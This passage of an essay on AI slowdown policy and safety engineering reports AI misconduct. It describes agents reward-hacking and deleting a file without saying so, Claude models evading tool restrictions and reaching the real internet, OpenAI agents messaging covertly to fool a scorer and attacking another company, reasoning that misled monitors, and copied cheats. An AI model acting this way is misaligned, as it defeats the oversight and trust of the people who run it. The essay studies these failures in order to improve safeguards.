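The best time to pause can change too. In the main case it is right at the start. If half of the knowledge is lost but research also becomes three times as productive, the best time to start a 12-month pause is just after month 9, which lowers the risk to 27% instead of 30%. But none of these later pauses would keep the monthly hazard below the original cap, because they do not put the spare computing power into safety afterwards.

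### Which kind of slowdown is most robust?

Gan also simulates the AI Futures Project's four options and a pause that moves research computing power into safety. Each rule delays development by a year, and full speed carries a 75% risk of catastrophe in every case. The table shows the remaining risk under each rule.

| Rule | Main case | Safety research a quarter as productive | Productivity triples as AI improves |
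|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum shares | 16.4% | 59.7% | 11.8% |
| Pause, with more safety research | 20.2% | 54.2% | 19.7% |
| Pause, with everything for customers | 62.7% | 68.6% | 61.6% |
| Monthly risk cap | 64.5% | 99.5% | 10.0% |
| Older models for AI research | 68.2% | 87.1% | 56.1% |

The risk cap is the best rule in one case and the worst in another. In the simulation, the company slows down only when its hazard reaches the cap, so it spends most of the extra time operating its most dangerous models. If safety research is unproductive, the long exposure to those models does more harm than the research prevents.

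In the main case, learn-then-replay obeys the same cap and leaves a risk of only 2%. But the cap would also allow a company to run a hazard of 0.0492 every month for 30 months, which gives a 77% total chance of catastrophe. A government that cares about total risk should limit that as well, for example by giving companies a fixed amount of hazard for the whole period.

The AI Futures Project argues for slowing down late. Fixed shares delay AI most while it is still fairly weak, but later months are more valuable because stronger AI could help much more with safety research. The last column supports this view, because the cap does slightly better than minimum shares when research becomes three times as productive.

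The gain is small compared with the loss if the view is wrong. Under minimax regret, the best choice across these three cases is minimum shares, which are never more than 5.5 points worse than the best rule, while the cap is 48.1 points worse in the main case. Under maximin, it is the pause with more safety research. A real cap could do better than the simulated one, which companies obey only by slowing down and moving computing power. The AI Futures Project also expects companies to withdraw misaligned models and choose safer designs.

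### A speed limit that follows the evidence

In Gan's model, the government writes its rules before it learns how productive safety research is. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) studies a regulator that can change the rules as evidence arrives. In this model, a company learns about the dangers of a technology both by expanding it and by waiting. The regulator doesn't know what the company will find out, or exactly how much the company cares about harm to others.

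They prove that an adaptive speed limit gives the best worst-case guarantee. The regulator works out how far it would expand the technology by each date if it were in charge and had only its own information. It forbids the company to go further but doesn't tax or subsidise anything below that limit. When the regulator learns more, it revises the limit.

Suppose expanding an AI system brings society a gain of 10 if the system is safe and a loss of 30 if it is dangerous. Ignoring the value of waiting for more evidence, expansion is worthwhile for society if the chance that the system is safe exceeds 75%. The company receives the same gain but bears only 10 of the loss, so it would expand if that chance exceeded 50%.

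If both think the chance is 65%, the limit stops the company from taking a risk that is bad for society. If evidence raises the regulator's estimate to 80%, the regulator allows expansion. If the company then runs private tests that lower its own estimate to 40%, it will stop without being told to. The company can therefore make society safer by acting on what it privately knows, but it can't exceed the limit just because it is more willing to take risks.

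The limit also has a drawback. Suppose the company has good private evidence that the chance is 90%, but the regulator still thinks it is 65%. The regulator will hold the company back, because it cannot distinguish good evidence from wishful thinking.

An earlier paper by Koh and Sanguanmoo, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), shows why a tax alone is riskier. If a technology causes rare but enormous disasters, every year without one makes the company a little more optimistic. It may keep paying the tax and expanding long after the regulator would have stopped. A fixed limit prevents this. Koh and Sanguanmoo stress that the regulator can raise the limit, so robustness doesn't require stopping progress forever.

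Koh and Sanguanmoo also find that, when the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the adaptive limit is the only rule that both has the best guarantee and never gives the regulator a reason to replace it. This is valuable in AI policy because companies will press governments to relax any rule that begins to hurt them.

Their proof relies on strong assumptions. Only one company develops the technology, so no competitor can tempt it to ignore bad news. The technology is either good or bad, and nobody can undo its expansion. The company knows at least as much as the regulator, and would rather stop than expand a technology it knew to be harmful. The regulator can fully enforce the limit.

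The regulator also has to start with an estimate of the probability that the technology is dangerous. The guarantee covers uncertainty about what the company will learn and want, but not the dispute over how dangerous AI is. Two regulators who started with estimates of 5% and 75% would set very different limits, and they couldn't use the theorem to determine which estimate was right.

Adapting the plan could still reduce the service value lost under Gan's guarantee. The strictest plan and the one that loses the least value both begin with 7.5 months in which all computing power goes to safety research. A government could start without choosing between them and try to measure productivity during that time. If it established that productivity was at least the fitted value, it could let development resume, and the loss would be 4.1% of five-year service value instead of 13%. Otherwise, the company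 would continue this research for the full year. Neither paper models this combination, and nobody yet knows how to make the measurement it requires.

### Can delay cost too much?

Gan's service value includes what customers would gain from AI but excludes the loss of people who die before AI leads to a cure for their disease. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years and greatly speed up economic growth. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later.

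The best argument against delay combines these deaths with the doubt about safety research. About 60 million people die each year, roughly 0.75% of everyone alive. If safe, advanced AI could have saved them, a year's delay would cause more deaths than most wars. The benefit of the delay depends on research that may not work. If the research achieves nothing, minimum shares raise the risk in Gan's simulation from 75% to about 80%, because people live with dangerous models for longer.

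The reply is that a catastrophe would kill or disempower everyone, including the people whom AI would have cured. Let *P*₀ be the chance of catastrophe without a delay and *P*₁ the chance after a year's delay. Even if we count only people alive today, and assume that safe AI would prevent every death, the delay is worthwhile when

0.9925 × (1 − *P*₁) > 1 − *P*₀.

If *P*₀ is 10%, the delay has to lower the risk only to about 9.3%. Gan's fitted productivity implies a much larger reduction, with each year of ordinary safety research removing about 64% of the remaining hazard. On that assumption, and if computing power stood still, a delay would be worth extending to five years at a full-speed risk of 75% and to three years at 10%, but even one year would be too long at 1%.

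This rough calculation makes delay look worse than it is because it assumes that AI would prevent all deaths at once and gives no weight to future generations. It also leaves out illness and poverty that AI could relieve without saving a life, which makes delay look better. It still shows that people should favour haste if they think the risk is already very low or that more safety research would barely reduce it. The AI Futures Project thinks the United States could delay for at most about a year on its own, so longer delays would need an international agreement.

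Amodei believes strongly in both the benefits and the dangers of AI. In September he called for companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build it first. He instead proposes laws, including speed limits to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement. As the head of a leading AI company, he has an interest in how any such law is written, but his position shows that someone can take the downsides of delay seriously and still want to slow down.

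Governments can also reduce that loss without giving up much safety. Under the strictest version of learn-then-replay, all customers would lose access to AI, including medical researchers. Gan's formulas imply that reserving 5% of computing power for medicine throughout would raise the minimum productivity only from 0.69 to about 0.71, because extra computing power has diminishing returns in safety research.

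## Does safety engineering transfer to AI?

A cap on monthly risk works only if somebody can estimate how dangerous an AI system is. Regulators ask nuclear plant operators and aircraft makers for such estimates, and many AI safety proposals borrow those industries' methods. Engineers developed these methods for machines with helpful properties, six of which matter most.

| Condition | What engineers use it for |
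|---|---|
| Failure data | Estimating how often things go wrong |
| Known physical limits | Deciding what load a part must never carry |
| A stable design | Applying past experience to the next unit built |
| Parts they can analyse separately | Calculating how the whole will behave |
| Testing to destruction | Finding the real breaking point |
| A regulator able to stop operation | Keeping a faulty machine out of use until someone repairs it |

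Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, meets some of these conditions far better than others.

### Plenty of failures, but from the wrong model

Data on small failures are plentiful. The best-studied kind is reward hacking, in which an AI agent cheats to pass the check on a task instead of doing the work. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on 1 December 2026, and one of its tests measures how often agents do this, averaged over 25 scenarios. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was using, and finished without reporting it. The table combines rates from the tracker with rates from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

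| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The highest cheating rate is nearly eighty times the lowest, so one model's rate is little help in predicting another's. Knowing the developer helps somewhat, because OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest rates. But Anthropic's Opus 5 cheated more than three times as often as its Opus 5.5. The estimates are also rough. For example, the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%.

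If ordinary work offered the same temptations as the test, even an agent with the lowest cheating rate, 0.8%, would have a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 tasks (1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰).

Testers may also miss some cheating. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) counts a model as cheating when it goes outside the scope of a task or does something the rules forbid. In its cybersecurity tests, five models tried to cheat in between 7.8% and 14.1% of attempts, according to *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026). The institute treats these figures as lower bounds because the AI monitor it used to find cheating can overlook some cases. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids this problem by planting loopholes in the tasks, so that a program can tell for certain whether an agent used one. The count is reliable for the planted loopholes, but an agent may still find others.

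Records of AI failures are much poorer outside the laboratory. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents, of which an AI classifier rated 3.4% as severe. Nobody has verified the complaints or knows how many tasks went well, so we can't calculate a failure rate from them.

AI developers do have one advantage over aircraft makers, which is that a test run is cheap. If a system fails with probability *p* on each run, the chance of *n* clean runs in a row is

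(1 − *p*)ⁿ,

which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. A thousand clean runs therefore show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. Showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million. Developers could manage that many, but the runs would have to resemble real use, and the count would start again with each new model.

### A load that looks for a way round

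Engineers can look up in a table the stress at which a grade of steel gives way, but no such table exists for AI. Anthropic said in July that companies test models before release because they do not yet know what the models can do (Fortune, 2026). Computing power is a partial substitute, since it is physical and a government can limit it. But such a limit weakens over time, as better algorithms let developers get more capability from the same number of chips.

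The design of AI systems also keeps changing. An airliner model can fly for decades, which gives mechanics and regulators time to learn how it fails. The five newest models in Gray Swan's tracker come from only two developers and are dated within eight days of one another.

Another difference is that a physical load, such as snow on a roof, doesn't search for the weakest beam. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude models coming much closer to doing so. When a restriction blocked a model's task, the model sometimes worked around it instead of stopping, for example by reaching data that required a token or a fee, or by using link-shortening services to get past the limits of its browsing tool. Models also ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw and submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Anthropic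 says these cases had minimal impact.

This matters for any calculation that treats load and strength as independent, as the beam example did. Suppose a company has 20 restrictions, each with a 1% chance of containing a gap (invented figures). An agent that runs into one of them at random has a 1% chance of getting through, while an agent that tries all 20 has an 18% chance of finding a gap (1 − 0.99²⁰), even though the restrictions are equally good in both cases.

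Engineers also often test parts separately and calculate how the whole will behave. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) shows that this method can fail badly for teams of AI agents. In 17 experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents, agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it. When agents could see from the record that a teammate's cheating had succeeded, 94% cheated too.

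In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Someone who measured only the 2% rate would expect about five of the 256 agents to cheat. If every agent had a cheating neighbour, the 44% rate would imply about 113.

Agents may also communicate when their developers think they can't. Faisal reports that roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents, which should have been isolated during a cybersecurity test in July, exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board. They looked for ways to fool the test's scoring program and ended up attacking another company, Hugging Face.

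### Can anyone test AI to destruction?

Aircraft makers bend a wing until it snaps to learn how much safety margin it had. AI testers can likewise push a model's safeguards until they fail, and can do so much more cheaply because breaking one copy leaves the rest unharmed. In a public competition run by Gray Swan in November 2026, participants sent 5.7 million messages trying to make models break their rules, and 157,308 of them succeeded. AI may meet this condition better than aviation does.

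Loss of control is different, because testing it fully would mean causing the accident. Researchers have to use simulations, and a model may behave differently if it notices that it is in one. In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Someone had misconfigured the test environments, so models that had been told they were offline could reach the real internet. Anthropic then recreated a version of the most serious incident. The model responsible, Claude Mythos 5, took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30%.

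The newer models did this only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. They might behave well in reality, or they might convince themselves that reality is a simulation, roughly as Mythos 5 did. Anthropic is cautious about drawing conclusions from the result. An engineer whose wing snaps in a test would not have this difficulty interpreting what happened.

Aviation authorities around the world grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019 after two crashes and kept it grounded until they accepted the repairs. AI has no regulatory oversight this firm. After Anthropic's October report, the White House directed AI companies to secure their systems, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). Anthropic itself decided to switch off live internet access for its internal tests. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission order a general-purpose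 model off the market, but that would do little about accidents during testing and internal use.

### Borrowing the methods anyway

Researchers have adapted several engineering methods to AI despite these gaps. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) cites two 2025 proposals that draw on nuclear power and aviation, one by Wisakanto and colleagues and one by Campos and colleagues. Wisakanto's group adapted probabilistic risk assessment, which nuclear engineers use to estimate how often a chain of failures will end in disaster.

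The analyst starts with an event that could begin an accident and lists the protections that would have to fail afterwards. The frequency of the accident is

*F* = *f* × *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃,

where *f* is how often the starting event happens and each *p* is the chance that a protection fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. Adding up *F* for every chain gives the total. Suppose a model tries to get around a restriction 200 times a year, an automatic blocker misses 5% of attempts, a second monitor misses 10% of those, and a human reviewer misses 10% of what remains. Serious breaches would then happen 200 × 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1 times a year, or once a decade.

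Now suppose that the explanation that fooled the monitor also fools the reviewer, who misses 80% instead of 10%. The frequency rises to 0.8 a year. These figures are invented, but a model's reasoning can mislead monitors in practice. Anthropic found that monitors reading its models' written reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning persuaded them that the environment was simulated. A stuck valve can also disable two safety systems at once, but it doesn't produce explanations that could mislead an inspector.

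The total also covers only the chains someone has listed. Anthropic's tests had never included a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no permitted solution, so an assessment based on them would have left that chain out. Wisakanto's group tries to reduce such omissions by working systematically through a system's abilities, knowledge and access to tools, and tracing how each could lead to harm. This should produce a longer list, but nobody can check whether it is complete.

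Touzet and colleagues, who described the shortage of data behind AI risk estimates, reviewed nuclear power, aviation and other fields. Every sector they reviewed combined firm guarantees against unacceptable events with estimated probabilities for other events. They recommend the same combination for AI, but acknowledge that today's models do not allow such guarantees, and call for new designs that would.

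Gutfraind and Bier argue that full probabilistic assessment is impractical for systems as new as AI, especially against opponents who adapt, so they collect more than 100 strategies that need no probabilities. Examples from engineering include isolating a hazard, limiting how much damage one failure can do, and keeping an easy way back to a safe state. A company can use these today, but it still needs some estimate of risk to decide how many are enough.

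### The trouble with safety cases

AI companies have made more progress with safety cases than with other safety engineering methods. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965. Anthropic came close to writing one in a report arguing that its summer 2025 models did not pose a significant risk of sabotage. It defined sabotage as actions that models take on their own and that contribute to a later catastrophe.

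*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) argues that AI safety cases have lost much of what made safety cases useful in engineering. Its main complaint is that AI safety cases usually address whether a finished model is safe to release, whereas engineers start the argument during design and keep revising it until they scrap the machine. An aircraft is safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, so successful test flights are only one part of the case for its safety.

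They also find errors in how the arguments work. In one published example, test results support a claim that a model poses no new risk of cyberattack, but no argument explains why they justify it. Another proposal splits the case into parts, such as one for the first stage of training, and this hides how decisions at one stage affect the next. AI companies also have few industry standards for what evidence is good enough.

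Their own example begins with the goal that a system will not lead to catastrophe. It then lists what the developer did during development, at release and afterwards to address two dangers: deceptive models and help with weapons of mass destruction. A named person has to accept whatever risk remains. They mention research by OpenAI and Apollo Research that cut a measure of scheming from over 10% to under 1%, and that person would be responsible for accepting the last 1%.

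The criticism about timing is right, but a fuller record of decisions would be weaker evidence for AI than for aircraft. An aerospace engineer knows why a thicker spar makes a wing stronger, but an AI developer can document every training choice and still be unable to explain how those choices affected the model's behavior. For example, Anthropic searched its training records for the source of Mythos 5's biased reasoning and did not find a definitive cause.

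Feakins and colleagues also hope that the British ALARP test can deal with dangers so severe that any chance of them seems intolerable, but it can do so only after someone has put a finite value on the catastrophe. If human extinction counts as an infinite loss, every measure that makes it slightly less likely has an infinite benefit. No cost is then grossly disproportionate, so the developer must take every such measure, including not building the system.

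Safety cases can also become a formality. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that its safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because the people who wrote it assumed that an aircraft that had flown successfully for thirty years must be safe. AI developers have much less experience to make them complacent, but they have a stronger commercial reason to conclude that a model is ready.

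### Probes, reactors and hackers

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think better paperwork would not address the main problem. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they compare AI with three fields where engineers often fail despite great effort, and argue that AI combines the hardest features of each.

Space probes are hard to get right because engineers can't reach them after launch, and tests on the ground don't fully reproduce conditions in space. NASA could still send new software to its Viking 1 lander on Mars, until a faulty command in 1982 overwrote the data that pointed its antenna at Earth. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI developers face a similar problem, because they do all their testing before a system is powerful enough to escape control, and the failure that matters comes after that point.

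Nuclear reactors are hard to control because they are fast and have narrow margins. Each atom that splits releases neutrons that can split others. In uranium fuel, more than 99% of the neutrons appear almost instantly, and about 0.65% appear later, some up to a minute later. While the chain reaction needs those late neutrons to keep growing, power rises slowly enough for operators to respond. Once it can grow without them, power can multiply many times in under a second, as it did at Chernobyl in 1986. An increase of less than 1% in neutron multiplication can therefore turn a manageable reactor into an exploding one. An AI that improves itself might likewise go from slow to fast growth before anyone could react.

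Computer security is hard because attackers look for flaws. A flaw that only one input in a trillion triggers will almost never matter in ordinary use, but an attacker who finds that input can use it every time. If a capable AI pursues an outcome its developers have tried to prevent, it could search their safeguards for such flaws.

Yudkowsky and Soares add that reactor designers understood the physics and programmers can read their code, whereas AI developers grow their models through training and understand little of the result. They conclude that nobody should build superhuman AI with anything like current methods.

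The best reply is that developers do not have to get everything right in one launch, because they release a series of models and can study the failures of each before building a stronger one. There is evidence that this works. Opus 5.5 cheats much less than Opus 5. In Anthropic's reconstruction of the incident, the rate of severe harm fell from 80% to 30% with newer models. Anthropic also reported substantial progress in preventing the blackmail that earlier research had found in invented scenarios.

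Each comparison also has a weak point. Engineers can reach a model in a data centre, unlike a space probe, and even a distant probe can sometimes be repaired while it still accepts commands. In 2024, NASA engineers revived Voyager 1, the most distant spacecraft, by moving its software away from a failed memory chip. Nobody has shown that AI has a threshold as sharp as a reactor's, and its measured progress still takes months to double. AI developers can also retrain a model, read its internal activity and try out a million copies of it beforehand, which network defenders cannot do with an attacker. In its four incidents, Anthropic found no sign of models coordinating, hiding evidence or pursuing goals beyond the task.

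Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that correcting weak models proves little about whether the first model able to resist correction can be corrected. Staged testing depends on each failure resembling earlier ones. Anthropic's September assessment partly supports both sides. It describes the incidents as more severe cases of known problems rather than a new kind of misalignment, as a believer in gradual correction would hope. But it says that testing before release did not show that the problems had become so severe.

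The comparisons assume a sudden threshold and a model that would try to cross it, so they don't show that disaster is nearly certain. They do identify when gradual correction would stop working, which is when a model can prevent people from correcting it. Developers don't know how close that point is, and the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic gives them less time between models to find out.

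### Which practices carry over?

None of the practices that engineers rely on transfers to AI unchanged, and none is useless.

| Practice | What carries over | What must change | Missing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margins | Stopping well short of a dangerous ability | Allow for rapid growth and misleading test scores | Where control would fail |
| Redundancy | Several checks before an action takes effect | Stop agents from learning one another's cheats | How often all the checks fail against a model trying to pass them |
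| Diversity | Checks that work in different ways | Choose checks by method, not by brand | Which combinations share a weakness |
| Staged testing | Small increases in ability and access | Repeat the tests after every change | Whether good behaviour in tests continues outside them |
| Incident reporting | Learning from other companies' accidents | Report near misses and the total number of runs | Comparable failure rates |
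| Independent audit | Outside access to records and staff | Cover training and internal use as well as release | Whether auditors find what developers miss |
| Ability to shut down | Stopping first and investigating afterwards | Design for a system that may resist | Whether it works on a model more capable than its monitors |

Safety margins need the most rethinking, because the danger can grow even when the failure rate stays the same. The Decoder reports UK AISI's warning that more capable models could do more damage when they cheat, even if they cheat no more often. If a new model cheats half as often as the old one but does three times as much harm each time, expected harm rises by 50%, even though a safety score based on how often it cheats would improve. A margin should therefore apply to harm as well as to the rate of failure, and a capability threshold should leave room for the next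 few months of progress.

Redundant safeguards work better when they differ in kind, as the shared weaknesses of alignment techniques suggested. In Anthropic's tests, its live blockers reliably caught the behaviour in the incidents, while the monitors that read the models' reasoning missed the worst incident. Adding a second reasoning monitor from another supplier might have helped little.

Incident reporting has already proved useful. Willison (2026) describes how Anthropic checked its own records after OpenAI disclosed its July accident and found three similar incidents. They involved six of the 141,006 test runs it reviewed, or about one in 23,500. That rate is an underestimate, because Anthropic later found a fourth incident in records its first search had missed, but it is still more useful than no rate. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude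 workarounds*, points out that the October report gives neither the number of incidents nor the number of runs.

However, reports should go to people, not into the shared records that agents work from. Pilots who read about another crew's mistake learn to avoid it, but in Vaid's experiments most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled as rejected. After seeing a successful cheat, 70% of agents cheated at a new task, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

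Outside auditors are necessary partly because models' accounts of their own behavior are unreliable. When UK AISI asked models about their cheating afterwards, they called it wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. Audits are becoming more serious. *What I learned from cheating clankers* (Wilson, 2026) cites an independent assessment of OpenAI's July accident by the AI safety groups METR and Redwood. METR also has at least eight weeks to investigate Anthropic's own incidents, with access to a wide range of records and to employees, whom Anthropic allows to share confidential information.

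But METR is there by agreement, and both sides have to consent to an extension, whereas a nuclear inspector doesn't need the plant's permission. Money can also compromise independence. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it sells private tests to the same developers it ranks.

The other practices depend on shutdown, because finding a danger is of little use if nobody can stop it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a system that monitors for attempts by a model to escape a test environment, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This is an emergency stop for a single task, but it works only if the system recognises the attempt. That makes it less dependable than the control rods in many reactors, which fall into the core when the power fails. A closer equivalent to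 those rods would be to withhold a connection or permission until someone has shown that it is safe, as Anthropic did when it cut off its tests from the internet.

An AI model might try to get around a shutdown, whereas a nuclear reactor does not try to restart itself after its control rods drop. Regulators would therefore need evidence that a shutdown works even when the model tries to get around it. Developers can gather some of that evidence now by running drills on models too weak to do serious damage if a drill fails.
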